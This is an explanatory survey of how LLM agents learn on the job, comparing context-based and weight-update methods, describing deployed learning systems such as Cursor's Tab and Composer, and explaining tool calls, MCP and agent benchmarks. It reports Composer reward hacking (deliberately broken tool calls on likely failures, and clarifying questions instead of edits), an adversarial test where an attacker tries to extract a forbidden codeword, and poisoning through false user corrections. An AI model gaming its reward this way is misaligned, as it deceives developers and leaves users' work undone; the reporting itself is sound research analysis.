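Two of the eight methods, GEPA and ACE, only edit text. SFT, SDFT, GRPO and SDPO train the weights. These four usually made one pass through 500 examples per stage, or about 16 updates. Cartridges trains a small cache to stand in for documents, and In-place TTT adjusts a few weights while the model reads.

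Harrington and colleagues use two misleading names, SDFT and SDPO. The teacher in their SDFT is the model as it was before the current stage, which mainly keeps the student from changing too much, whereas the original SDFT uses the model with a worked answer in its context. Their SDPO trains on pairs of better and worse answers, without the teacher that reads feedback in Hübotter and colleagues' original. Their results are therefore weak evidence about either original method.

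The first test moved from software tools to financial questions to biology. GEPA raised the finance score by almost 40%, then lost nearly all of that gain when it revised the prompt for biology. ACE showed the same pattern, but less severely. SDFT was the only method to finish at or above its starting score on all three subjects. Cartridges and In-place TTT forgot less than the prompt methods but also learned little.

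Answer formats may explain part of GEPA's loss. Each subject required its own format, and an answer in the wrong one scored zero, so a prompt rewritten for biology could cause a correct finance answer to score zero. The study let GEPA keep only one prompt across all three subjects, which is a fair test of a single all-purpose agent but a harsh one for a scaffold. A scaffold could have saved the finance prompt and brought it back for finance questions, as Cheng and colleagues' agent did with its skills.

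For the second test, the researchers compared copies of Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026. They trained the model on facts that had changed and tested it on both changed and unchanged ones, with scores from 0 to 1. GEPA did best on changed facts, reaching 0.24 in the last interval, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26, and SDFT's fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. GRPO gained an average of 1.6 points on changed facts without a similar drop on unchanged ones.

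Most of this pattern disappeared when the researchers cleaned the data. Many Wikipedia edits only change formatting or reorder a list, so they contain no new facts. In a second version of the test, a language model filtered out such edits, and partly correct answers earned partial credit. SFT and SDFT then didn't harm the model's knowledge of unchanged facts, but they didn't teach it the changed ones either. In a single run each, GRPO and SDPO reached about 0.22 on changed facts in the last interval, compared with 0.17 for the untrained model.

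If a supplier moves, a company would normally correct the address in its database and let the agent look it up. None of the eight methods in the study looks anything up, so the study can't show that changed facts require training.

In the third test, the model read a company's annual report and predicted whether its share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. The model trained on one year of reports at a time, from 2015 to 2020. Such reports contain only a faint signal of price movements, and the untrained model was right about half the time. GEPA, ACE and GRPO got worse at predicting price movements in future years. GEPA filled its prompt with general advice on financial analysis, and GRPO gave lucky guesses the same reward as good judgements.

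SDFT's accuracy on future years rose to about 62%, while its accuracy on past years stayed near 50%. This is weak evidence of learning, because by the end of the sequence only one future year remained, with 50 test reports. At that size, 62% means 31 right answers, and guessing would give about 25.

The fourth test is the closest to office work. An agent had to complete chains of up to ten steps in Gmail, where each step depends on the one before, such as creating a label, renaming it and then applying the renamed label to an email. An ACE playbook raised a 32-billion-weight model's success on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. Supervised training raised the 8-billion-weight model's success from zero to 40.0%.

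These two gains do not show whether text or training works better. The models differed, the smaller one learned from a larger one's successful runs, and the researchers did not hold out separate chains to test the playbook. Both approaches nearly always failed at ten steps, where the trained model succeeded 6.7% of the time.

Harrington and colleagues conclude that different kinds of change need different kinds of update, which fits their results. They also conclude that prompts alone are insufficient for most kinds of change, but their evidence for this is mainly the three-subject test, which a scaffold with one prompt per subject might have passed.

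### Keeping whole attempts in the context

*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) tested the context window under more favorable conditions, letting the agent keep complete records of earlier attempts instead of condensing them into advice. The agent, which ran on Qwen3.5-9B, worked through 109 tasks in four groups, each with its own fixed environment: 22 bugs in one Python project, 21 office tasks in one suite of apps, 22 temperature measurements in a simulated laboratory and 44 faulty queries to one financial database.

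The agent attempted each task 16 times, and its score was the success rate. It learned from these attempts only after they were scored. It also got one or two more rounds of 16 attempts, which it learned from but which did not count toward the score. Any gain over an agent without experience therefore had to come from what it had learned on earlier tasks.

The space for past attempts was 75,776 tokens. When it was full, one policy dropped the oldest attempts and another stopped adding new ones. Each policy had two versions, one that kept only successes and one that could also keep failures. The 14 ways of learning were these four policies, each combined with fixed weights, GRPO or SDPO, plus GRPO and SDPO without any retained attempts. The table shows success rates averaged over five task orders. Its context rows use the best policy, which kept only successes and stopped adding attempts once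 the space was full.

| Method | Python project | Office apps | Laboratory | Database | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 13.4% | 57.7% | 15.6% | 28.5% | 28.8% |
| SDPO only | 16.8% | 44.8% | 19.2% | 27.8% | 27.1% |
| GRPO only | 21.8% | 61.3% | 31.8% | 33.1% | 37.0% |
| Context only | 33.4% | 78.2% | 53.2% | 32.7% | 49.4% |
| Context and SDPO | 35.2% | 76.8% | 50.2% | 30.6% | 48.2% |
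| Context and GRPO | 37.6% | 74.5% | 58.1% | 36.3% | 51.6% |

Retained attempts raised mean success by 20.6 points, two and a half times the gain from GRPO alone. SDPO alone scored slightly below the agent that learned nothing, because it did much worse in the office apps.

Adding GRPO to the best context policy raised the average by another 2.2 points, which is not much larger than the uncertainty in the two averages. GRPO also raised the mean under all four context policies, which is stronger evidence for the combination. The largest gain, 6.3 points, came under the policy that could keep failed attempts and stopped adding new ones once the context was full. Under that policy, GRPO improved results in all 20 pairings of environment and task order. The same policy was the weakest without training, so it had more room to improve. In single runs on two other sets of 32 and 64 tasks, context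 with GRPO again came first among six methods.

The agent improved with surprisingly little experience. On the Python project, the policy that could keep failed attempts had room for only about three earlier tasks before it stopped adding more, yet it raised success from 13.4% to 35.6%. In a follow-up with single runs, attempts from each of the other three environments also improved success on the Python project, even though they contained nothing about that project. Much of the gain may come from a few examples of how to work through a task and finish it. That is valuable to a company, but the agent isn't learning over a career if it takes in no new examples after its fourth task.

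### Fewer lookups, fewer checks

With earlier attempts in its context, the agent spent less time exploring. It searched the Python code and surveyed the laboratory less, and it almost stopped reading the documentation for the office apps. It also left fewer attempts unfinished.

But it also skipped checks that the new task needed. In the database tasks, it increasingly submitted a corrected query without running it first. One office task required splitting a $119 electricity bill equally between four people. In one attempt, the agent with retained context alone asked each of the three roommates for $31.25 and submitted. The agent that also had GRPO training worked out the correct share of $29.75, read back the three payment requests and then submitted. It succeeded in all 16 of its attempts, compared with 10 of 16 for the agent with retained context alone.

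Across all four environments, adding GRPO kept lookups low and brought back some of the missing checks. This may be because GRPO reinforces whole successful attempts, including any checks they contain. Mirtaheri and colleagues hypothesise that SDPO's teacher may favour going straight to the answer because it has already seen a successful attempt or the feedback.

They also say they have not shown that the extra checks cause the higher scores. In one database task, the agent with context and GRPO ran a query in all 16 attempts but passed only twice. With SDPO instead of GRPO, it never ran a query but passed six times.

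To find out where the lessons were stored, the researchers took agents trained with context and GRPO, removed either the retained attempts or the trained adapter, and retested the agents on tasks they had already seen. On the Python project, one agent succeeded 43.8% of the time with both, 32.1% with only the adapter and 23.6% with only the attempts. In the office apps, it kept most of its performance with only the attempts, but did worse than the original model with only the adapter. The attempts and the adapter evidently held different lessons, and their relative value depended on the task.

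### The same facts in context and in weights

Context also has an advantage when the agent must draw conclusions from new facts. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) either placed documents containing invented facts in Gemini 1.5 Flash's context window or fine-tuned the model on them.

One set of facts described fictional celebrities. For some of them, the name always came before the description, as in a sentence saying that Daphne Barrington directed *A Journey Through Time*. The test gave the description and asked the model to choose the name. With all the sentences in its context, the model was almost always right. After fine-tuning, it was almost always wrong, because it chose names that had followed descriptions in training. A bookkeeper trained on "Northside Vans belongs to Harris" might similarly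 fail to mention Northside when asked what Harris owns.

Context also worked better than fine-tuning when the model had to combine two statements, such as "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon". The advantage was smaller in a richer invented world with 110 categories and 2,200 short articles. Fine-tuning alone taught the model to reverse some facts in that world, perhaps because related facts supported the same answer. When the articles gave only one fact about a category, context hardly helped either.

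The researchers also had a model read the documents in context and write out what followed from them, including reversed versions of the sentences. Fine-tuning on the documents and these inferences together worked about as well as putting the documents in context, and often better. So weights can hold flexible knowledge, but ordinary fine-tuning on the original sentences doesn't put it there. This method also relies on in-context learning to produce the extra training material.

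The main experiments used a single model. They also used mostly nonsense words, which may have made reasoning in context harder than with real names. For the largest datasets, the researchers put only an eighth of the documents in the context window, because the documents interfered with one another as the context grew. A company with years of records would face that problem on a much larger scale.

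### An opponent that keeps adapting

Weight updates performed clearly better in a different kind of test. In *CLaaS*, Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B follow a set of rules while another model tried to trick it into breaking one. For example, a rule might forbid revealing a codeword. The attacker had up to three tries per scenario, with feedback after each so it could adjust its approach. Qwen3-8B went through 100 scenarios in five groups of 20.

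The researchers wanted each situation to occur only once, as it would in real use. This ruled out GRPO, so they used three other reinforcement-learning methods, SDPO, PPO and REINFORCE++. The context version kept a record of earlier attacks and feedback in the defender's instructions.

| Method | Final success, all groups | Success on groups not yet met | Loss on earlier groups |
|---|---|---|---|
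| No learning | 27.2% | not reported | not reported |
| Context | 24.1% | 28.3% | 8.9 points |
| REINFORCE++ | 43.9% | 37.0% | 8.3 points |
| PPO | 49.0% | 37.6% | 5.4 points |
| SDPO | 75.2% | 61.2% | 4.2 points |

The middle column, which Fallah and colleagues call forward transfer, averages the scores on all groups still to come without subtracting the starting score. In the invented table for the bookkeeper, it would be (36 + 22 + 30) / 3, or 29.3, while the measure Harrington and colleagues use gives 8. The context version's 28.3% is therefore barely better than no learning, while SDPO's 61.2% is a large improvement on scenarios it had not trained on.

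The task suits training. The defender has to obey every rule at once, while the attacker needs to find only one weakness. Each scenario combines the rules differently, so an old example may not fit the next one. But the feedback after a failure always contains the same general lesson, that the system's instructions take priority over the user's request, and the defender has to apply it in every scenario. SDPO had many chances to instil this disposition because it could reuse an experience for up to 50 updates. With only one update per experience, final success was 45.3%.

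The context version was also weak, with 20,000 tokens, about a quarter of what Mirtaheri and colleagues allowed, and no complete successful answers for the defender to imitate. Fallah and colleagues didn't test context and training together. Their result is good evidence that small weight updates can teach a general defensive habit, but weaker evidence that context can't.

### Why the studies seem to disagree

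The four studies measured different things:

| Study | What the model met | When the researchers tested it | What the context held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harrington and colleagues | New subjects, changed facts, later years, chains of actions | Mostly after each stage, including on old material | One prompt or playbook |
| Mirtaheri and colleagues | 21 to 44 tasks in one environment | Before it learned from each task | Complete past attempts |
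| Lampinen and colleagues | A fixed set of documents | After it had the documents, on what followed from them | The documents or a sample |
| Fallah and colleagues | 100 scenarios with an adapting attacker | After each group, on all groups | Past attacks and feedback |

Whether forgetting affects a score depends on the timing of the test. Harrington and colleagues tested the model on subjects it had already moved on from. Mirtaheri and colleagues' main score includes no such test, so an agent could forget everything unrelated to its database without scoring lower. A prompt tailored very closely to one job will therefore score badly in the first study and well in the second. The second study is the better guide for a bookkeeping agent that stays with one company, and the first for a single agent that serves many.

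The studies also put different kinds of text in context. GEPA and ACE condense experience into instructions, whereas Mirtaheri and colleagues kept the experience itself. Plain history also beat ACE in Continual Learning Bench. Some of the apparent conflict between context and weights therefore comes from this difference in the text used.

GRPO's results depend on conditions that few workplaces offer. In the study by Mirtaheri and colleagues, it used 32 attempts at every task, each graded automatically. A bookkeeper cannot pay the same invoice 32 times to find the best method. A company could build a practice copy of its ledger, but someone would still have to write the tests that grade each attempt.

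The best candidate for staying outside the weights is knowledge about one workplace, such as where the code is, which column holds the price and what command format an app accepts. A lookup or a few examples can supply it, and an accountant can correct it when it changes. The case for training is stronger for habits that must hold in every task, such as resisting a persuasive request or checking work before submitting it. Even there, a scaffold could block a submission until the agent has run a check. Mirtaheri and colleagues suggest requiring checks as a future experiment, which would show whether part of GRPO's contribution could also come from outside the weights.

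### Small models and short streams

The three studies that compared context with repeated weight updates trained models with 8 or 9 billion weights. Two of them also switched off the reasoning that such models can write out before answering. A frontier model might check its work without extra training, which would leave GRPO less to restore. It might also make better use of notes, as newer models did in Epoch AI's board game. But self-distillation also worked better with larger models, so using a stronger model could improve the results of both context and weight updates. These experiments do not show which would improve more.

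The length of the task stream may matter even more. In the main comparison by Mirtaheri and colleagues, GRPO alone matched the best context policy only on the longest stream, 44 database tasks, where it scored 33.1% against 32.7%. Training may catch up as experience accumulates, or it may work better on database tasks.

On the Python project, the space for past attempts ran out even in a short stream of tasks. By the end, the policy that dropped the oldest attempts had room for about six of the 21 earlier tasks. At that rate, a window of a million tokens would hold about 84 tasks. None of these experiments ran long enough to compare selection, summaries and further training over months of work.

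## Are any deployed systems learning from their users today?

Yes, although the clearest example, a code editor, learns from its users collectively rather than individually. Its maker, Cursor, updates the weights of some of its models several times a day based on what programmers do with the output. Most other products that companies describe as learning either store notes or retrain their model from time to time.

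### Three meanings of "learning"

A product that stores notes, such as ChatGPT with its memory, can apply a user's correction in the next conversation without changing the model's weights. With periodic retraining, a company collects user data for weeks or months, trains a new version on it and replaces the old one. With live updates, the company changes the weights within hours of a user's response, releases the updated model and collects users' responses to it.

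Announcements often don't make clear which of these a product does. BASENOR's *Grok 4.20 Is Live* (2026) reports that Elon Musk promised weekly upgrades to the Grok assistant and asked users for feedback. Those upgrades could come from retraining, a better prompt or ordinary bug fixes. OpenAI is equally vague about how Dots learn.

Google lets customers of Vertex AI, its platform for building commercial AI applications, train LoRA adapters for Gemini, according to Transformer. That gives a customer its own variant, but Gemini does not automatically learn from the customer's conversations. Cursor's methods may spread to general assistants, since SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, has bought the company. SpaceXAI trained Grok 4.5 "alongside Cursor", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), but this does not show that Grok's weights change between releases.

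### From a key press to a new model

Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. It runs every time someone types a character or moves the cursor, and it handles over 400 million requests a day. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describes the training loop:

1. The current model shows a suggestion or stays silent.
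2. The programmer accepts or rejects what appears.
3. Cursor's software turns that response into a reward.
4. Training makes rewarded actions more likely and penalised ones less likely.
5. Cursor releases the new checkpoint, a saved version of the weights, and starts again.

One round took 1.5 to 2 hours in September 2025. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and silence 0. If p is the chance that the programmer will accept, then:

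expected reward = 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance has an expected reward of 0.15, so it is worth showing. At 10%, the expected reward is −0.15, so showing nothing is better. The actual reward also depends on the suggestion's length and any further suggestions that follow.

The frequent releases follow from the mathematics of the method, known as policy gradient:

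direction of the weight change = average of [reward × gradient of log(probability of the action)]

The gradient is the change in the weights that would raise the action's probability fastest. The formula holds only for on-policy training, so Cursor needs new responses after every update.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If users accepted 25 of every 100 suggestions from the old model, they would accept about 25 of the 79 that the new model would make in the same situations. The number of rejected suggestions would fall from 75 to about 54, while the number accepted would stay about the same. The published figures are therefore good evidence that the model learned when not to make a suggestion, but not that it learned to write better code.

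A fixed model with a filter might achieve some of the same benefit. Jain reports that a programmer who examined GitHub Copilot in 2022 found that it used a small separate model with 11 inputs to score each request, and showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Jain does not compare such a filter with live training.

### Live training for an agent

Composer is Cursor's coding agent, which reads files, runs commands and edits code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a similar loop that takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions, converts users' responses into rewards and updates all of Composer's weights. It then runs its own tests and releases the new checkpoint if it finds no significant decline.

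Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which gives different users different versions. Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and responses arrived 10.3% sooner. An individual programmer would hardly notice improvements this small.

Composer 2 started from Kimi K2.5, an open model with a trillion weights, about 70 times as many as the largest model in the continued-training experiments. Federico Cassano, who leads research on Composer 2, says in *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, a podcast from the investor Sequoia Capital, that Cursor trains on real use as well as in simulation. If that includes Composer 2, frequent weight updates are practical even at this scale, at least for one kind of work.

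Live training still contributes only a small part of Composer's ability. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which provided much of the infrastructure, calls it the "cherry on top". In a simulation, Cursor can have the model attempt the same task 16 or 128 times and compare the results, but the model gets only one attempt at a real request. Much of the hardware also sits idle while the next responses come in. Cassano adds that people will not use a bad model, so it has to be good before it can receive any feedback.

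Jackson and colleagues also report two cases of reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing what its developers want. At first, Cursor discarded attempts that contained an invalid tool call. Composer then started making broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded attempt could not earn a negative reward. Cursor now counts such calls as failures. Later, Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it did not write. The share of responses with edits dropped until Cursor noticed and changed the reward.

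Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is easier to catch with real users than in a simulation, because real users complain when their work does not get done. But this depends on users noticing the problem. For example, a bookkeeping agent with a similar reward might start querying every awkward invoice, and the owner might think it was being careful.

### Retraining on what people keep

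Tencent's code-completion tool, CodeBuddy, shows that a company can gain a lot without updating the weights every few hours. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the tool learned from the code that programmers at Tencent Cloud eventually left in their files. Over 10,000 people used it each day, making an average of 273 requests each, or about 2.7 million in total.

Echo uses the text before and after the cursor as anchors and tracks what the programmer writes between them, stopping when the programmer moves to another file or changes an anchor. A larger language model trims the result to the length of one suggestion. Automatic checks then remove faulty code, passwords and personal information, and ordinary supervised training teaches the suggestion model to produce what remains. The finished code is more informative than the feedback Tab uses because it contains a better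 answer, whereas a rejection only shows that a suggestion was wrong.

Programmers accepted 25.7% of the model's suggestions at first and 35.7% five months later. Among users outside Tencent the rate rose from 25.0% to 37.6%, so the model had learned more than one company's habits. But during that time the engineers were also improving how they extracted, filtered and mixed the data, and they trained mainly on a fixed set of 50,000 examples. The rise therefore reflects their work more than the model's accumulating experience. More experience did help in a separate offline test, where scores improved as the training set grew from 30,000 to 200,000 examples.

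Other companies can now buy periodic retraining as a service. The startup Trajectory retrains its customers' models weekly, and MediaPost reports that updating them hourly or after every interaction is still a goal. Its customers include the legal AI company Harvey and the customer-support company Decagon. Business feedback often arrives after the model has changed, and AI Engineer reports that Trajectory has extended SDPO, the self-distillation method for learning from feedback, to handle this delay. Trajectory's founders insist on keeping people in control of the training, according to Inc. Russia.

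Research on logged conversations gives this approach some support. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) applies SDPO to ordinary conversations, using the user's next message as feedback. Training on real conversations from a public collection improved how well models followed instructions without harming their other abilities. Logged conversations cannot show what happens when each update changes the next day's conversations.

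### One user and thirty tasks a day

*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) tested repeated updates in a setting much closer to an agent with one employer. A small model with 0.6 billion weights handled 30 shopping requests a day in a simulated online shop, and a simulated user reacted to each result. Every night, the system trained a LoRA adapter on the attempts a judge had accepted, along with some recent lessons. Kongsilp scored the agent out of 100 on shopping tasks it had never trained on.

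| What decided which attempts became lessons | Average score on day 14 |
|---|---|
| No learning | 14.2 |
| The agent's own judgement, with the user's words | 23.1 |
| The agent's own judgement | 27.0 |
| The user's verdict, read without error | 41.6 |
| The true outcome | 63.2 |

The agents that judged themselves did well at first, averaging 45 and 55 on day 7, but declined as they learned from more of their failures. In a year-long version, five agents that judged themselves partly by the user's words peaked at an average of 52 around day 6 and ended at 5. An agent trained on true outcomes scored 61 on day 365.

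The experiments on continued training used short sequences, whereas in that last result a model kept its new skill through a year of nightly updates, although this was a single run and the skill was narrow. Training mostly taught the agents to complete a purchase. They bought something in 19% of the tests before training and in 99% after two weeks of learning from true outcomes, but their purchases matched the requests no better than before.

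Kongsilp then made the simulated user react more like a person and added a separate model to interpret the reactions. Three of five agents collapsed after the first night because that model mistook polite resignation for success. One to three lessons based on this mistake were enough to make an agent collapse. In one case, the agent had bought nothing, and the user thanked it warmly for trying and left.

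With a stricter interpreter that accepted only clear verdicts, four of five agents scored 53 to 60 on day 14 but fell to between 9 and 22 by day 60. Their lessons remained accurate, but there were too few of them. In a customer-service test, the simulated customer could not see whether the agent had made the right change to a booking or order, and 80% of the lessons came from failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. Even training on true outcomes lowered the overall score in that test, so inaccurate feedback was not the only problem.

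The models in these experiments were tiny, and a frontier model would probably judge its own work better. But it still could not learn from a user what the user doesn't know. The business owner may not know that the bookkeeper coded the van lease wrongly, and may thank it for closing the month.

### Ten thousand adapters

A product can train one shared model on everyone's feedback, as Cursor does, or give each customer an adapter. The memory that adapters need is modest. Suppose an adapter covers four tables of weights in each of a model's 80 layers, and each table has 8,192 rows and columns. With U and V 16 columns and 16 rows wide:

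weights per adapter = 80 × 4 × 2 × 8,192 × 16 ≈ 84 million

At 2 bytes per weight, each customer's adapter takes up 168 MB, and adapters for 10,000 customers take up about 1.7 TB, which fits on one disk. If 1% of the customers are active at any moment, their adapters take up 17 GB of fast memory. In the earlier key-value cache example, 168 MB held only 512 tokens of conversation. The server can also process many customers' requests together, because they share the original weights and differ only in the small adapter calculations.

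Training requires more resources. One night's training in the shop experiment took a median of two minutes on a single graphics processor. For 10,000 customers, that would be about 333 processor-hours every night. If training time grew in proportion to model size, a model with 70 billion weights would need about 39,000 processor-hours. Weekly updates would cut this to a seventh, and customers with nothing new for the model to learn could be skipped.

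Adapters also tie a customer to one version of the model. An adapter stores changes to particular weights, so when the developer replaces the model, the company generally has to train a new adapter from saved examples. If the shared model changed every five hours, as Composer can, the private adapters could need retraining just as often. A notes file avoids this problem because any new model can read it.

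These are operational obstacles. The techniques exist, and a company can estimate what they cost.

### Private data and false lessons

A shared model may repeat one company's information to another. Echo's filters look for passwords and personal details, which often have recognisable formats, but a confidential discount from Harris looks like any other number. Dong and colleagues accept that learning from live sessions requires rigorous anonymisation to protect proprietary logic. Sometimes the developer cannot see the relevant data. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) points out that the server training a model usually has no access to the user's systems.

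Separate adapters largely prevent leaks between customers, and a company that leaves can have its adapter deleted. They do not prevent leaks within a company. A database can hide salaries from everyone outside payroll, but an adapter trained on payroll records may reveal them to anyone who can query the agent. The company could train separate adapters for different levels of access, but each adapter would then have less data to learn from.

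Separate adapters also make false feedback more dangerous. If someone deliberately rejected 1,000 good Tab suggestions, those rejections would make up 0.00025% of a day's requests. If an accountant corrects 20 entries a month and a dishonest supplier adds three false corrections, the false ones make up 13% of what the accountant's adapter learns from. With only 23 corrections a month, a person could approve each one before training, but would have to know the right answer. Protecting against crude attacks is therefore mostly an operational problem, whereas there is no known way to learn reliably from users who cannot see the outcome.

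### Testing a model that keeps changing

Rollback is simple in principle because the company can keep old checkpoints or adapters and restore one. But this loses anything useful the agent has learned since then, and it doesn't undo the ledger entries that the faulty version made. Noticing the fault is harder than rolling back. In Sequoia Capital's *Continual Learning*, one of Trajectory's founders advises companies to make every step of an agent's work traceable and to build tests from real use. The company could run such a test on a bookkeeping agent before each update, using old invoices with verified answers.

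A company with one agent cannot easily copy Cursor's A/B test. Suppose 80% of the bookkeeper's entries survive the accountant's review, and an update raises that by a relative 2.28%, to 81.8%. By a standard calculation, detecting the difference reliably would take about 7,700 entries for each version, or over 15 months at 1,000 transactions a month. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version of Cursor's loop that also relies on an A/B test before release.

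Safety testing has a larger version of this problem. A model that changes every five hours goes through about 1,750 versions a year, and weekly updates to 10,000 adapters would produce 520,000. Automatic tests can cover all of these versions, but specialists who spend weeks looking for dangerous behaviour can examine only a few, and their report may describe a version that users no longer have. Companies can restrict what updates may change and repeat the full examination at intervals. Neither measure can guarantee that a property found in one version will survive later updates, and it isn't obvious that more computing would, so this part is a research problem.

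### What a code editor tells us about a bookkeeper

At 1,000 transactions a month, a bookkeeper would need over 33,000 years to handle as many transactions as Tab handles requests in a day. This comparison somewhat understates the value of the bookkeeper's data, because an accountant's correction contains the right answer, unlike a rejected suggestion. Echo made good use of 50,000 examples that contained the right answer. One bookkeeper would take more than four years to produce that many, but a hundred bookkeepers with different employers would take two weeks. Pooling their data can therefore teach a shared model general bookkeeping, but not an individual owner's preferences, such as how she wants her van lease filed.

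The delay before feedback also differs. Most Composer users respond within an hour, while an audit may come nine months after the mistake. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback on longer tasks to be rarer but clearer, because the user judges a finished result. Cassano says the interval between updates will have to grow with task length.

A judgement on the finished result also gives little information about which step went wrong. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a partial remedy for simulated training, where Cursor applies a method close to SDPO to a model with a trillion weights. If one tool call out of hundreds fails, the teacher receives a short hint at that point, and the correction applies only to that step. An accountant could supply a similar hint by marking the faulty entry, but if she reports only that the year's accounts don't balance, someone still has to find the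 entry before the agent can learn from it.

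## How do databases and APIs let a model act, and where do they fail?

A language model only produces text, so the bookkeeper can't send a payment by itself, whatever it has learned. Other software has to carry out the action, usually through an application programming interface (API), a set of requests that one program accepts from another. The databases in this section hold the company's live orders and accounts, not the agent's notes, so a wrong entry can cost money.

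### One refund, call by call

Suppose a customer has returned a $54 lamp and emails the company to ask for her money back. The agent could handle the request like this:

1. The scaffold puts a description of each available function into the context window, next to the email. The description, called a schema, gives the function's name and purpose and lists its arguments. A refund function might need a payment number, an amount and a reason.
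2. The model writes a structured request to look up order 4417. Nothing has happened yet, because the request is only text.
3. The scaffold checks that the arguments fit the schema and that the agent has permission to use the function. It then queries the order database and adds the result to the context. The lamp arrived on 3 May, and the customer paid by card.
4. The model requests a search of the company's policies. The result says that customers have 30 days to return goods and that refunds go to the original card.
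5. The model compares the dates and requests a $54 refund to that card. Because this call moves money, the scaffold may ask a person to approve it first.
6. The payment service returns a confirmation or an error, such as "payment not found". The model then either writes to the customer or corrects its request.

Software enforces only some of the company's rules. The payment service can reject an unknown payment number whatever the model writes. But if the 30-day limit appears only in the policy document, the model can still issue a refund on day 90.

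### What the Model Context Protocol standardises

Connecting ten AI applications to twenty services takes 200 connectors if every pair needs its own, but only 30 with a shared standard, because each application and each service then needs just one. Anthropic introduced such a standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in late 2024. A developer wraps a service in an MCP server, a program that lists the service's tools and runs them on request. *MCP-in-SoS* (2026), a paper on the risks of such servers, describes the same cycle as in the refund. The tool descriptions enter the model's context, the model picks a tool, and the server runs it and returns the result.

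MCP standardises the format of these messages, how programs state which features they support, and what a server can offer (tools, prompts, and resources such as files). It does not settle when a person must approve a call. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) describes a chat application that ran tools with no approval step. The model still has to choose the tool, fill in the arguments, put the calls in the right order and recognise when it has finished.

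A July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol gave the model slightly more to keep track of. PPC Land's *MCP forces ad tech to rebuild agent servers as sessions disappear* (2026) reports that the maintainers call it the largest revision since the protocol's launch. According to the project's changelog (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the protocol no longer has sessions that link one call to the next. A server that needs such a link now issues a handle, such as a number for a half-finished refund, and the model passes it back as an ordinary argument. The handle is kept in the context window, so a careless summary of the context could lose it.

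### Getting it right every time

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on customer-service work much like the refund. A second language model plays the customer from a hidden script. The retail part has 1,000 orders, 15 functions and 115 tasks, and the airline part has 50 tasks with more complicated rules. After each conversation, a program compares the database with the only correct final state and checks that the agent gave the customer the necessary information. The agent can word its replies freely, but it fails if it refunds the wrong card.

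A company needs an agent that handles the same request correctly every time. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced pass^k, the chance that k separate trials of a task all succeed. If an agent runs a task n times and succeeds c times, the estimate is:

pass^k = average over all tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k trials out of n. Suppose the agent gets the refund right in three of four trials. Its pass^1 is 75%. Three of the six pairs of trials contain only successes, so pass^2 is 50%, and pass^4 is zero. An older measure, pass@k, counts a task as solved if at least one of k trials succeeds. That suits a programmer who can test several drafts and keep the best, but not a company issuing refunds, which needs to get each one right the first time.

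GPT-4o, the best model in 2024, succeeded in 61% of single attempts at the retail tasks, but it succeeded in all eight attempts at a task less than 25% of the time (pass^8). If every task had carried the same 61% chance, eight successes in a row would have happened only about 2% of the time, so the agent must have solved some tasks almost always and others rarely. A company that knows which requests the agent handles reliably can give it those and handle the rest itself.

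Those scores are now out of date. *τ-knowledge*, an update from Sierra, the company behind the test, reports that frontier models routinely pass 80% of the retail and airline tasks on one attempt. The same is true of a telecom test from *τ²-Bench* (2025), in which the customer also has tools and the agent must guide her through part of the repair. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 99.3%. Part of the rise may come from changes to the tests, because Sierra's *τ³-Bench* corrected some tasks that had wrong or ambiguous answers.

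The newest part, τ-Banking, is much harder. It is almost certainly the set of banking requests on which Tablan and colleagues tested their memory store. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent 14 tools. Another 51 appear only in the bank's policy documents, so the agent has to read about them before it can use them. An average task needs about 19 documents and 9.5 tool calls.

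At the launch in March 2026, GPT-5.2 scored highest, solving 25.5% of tasks on one attempt and 9.3% on all four of four attempts. Sierra reports that GPT-5.5 later reached 37.4% and 20.6%. Qwen3.8 Max now leads Artificial Analysis' independent ranking, *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, with 51.3%, and Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3 are within a point of it. The best score has roughly doubled since March, although the test conditions may differ.

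Search is only part of the difficulty. When Shi and colleagues gave the agents the documents they needed, the best score at launch rose to only 39.7%. An agent can have the right document and still wrongly do what the customer asks. In one task, a customer who has lost her wallet asks the agent to freeze a card, but the policy for that card and her transaction history require the agent to cancel it.

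### A thousand tasks on real servers

In *MCP-Atlas*, Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on 1,000 tasks with 36 real MCP servers. The agent gets an average of 15 tools per task and needs about four of them. The request never names a tool or server, and nearly all tasks require at least two servers. A language model grades the final answer against a list of facts, and the agent passes if the answer covers at least 75% of them.

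Muse Spark scored highest with 82.2%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 with 79.1%. Changing the grader moved scores by two to five points, so small differences near the top mean little. Claude Haiku 4.5 came last with 40.2%. o3 Pro, a strong reasoning model from OpenAI, scored surprisingly low at 44.5%. In 40% of its failures, it called no tools, even though the answer depended on outside information.

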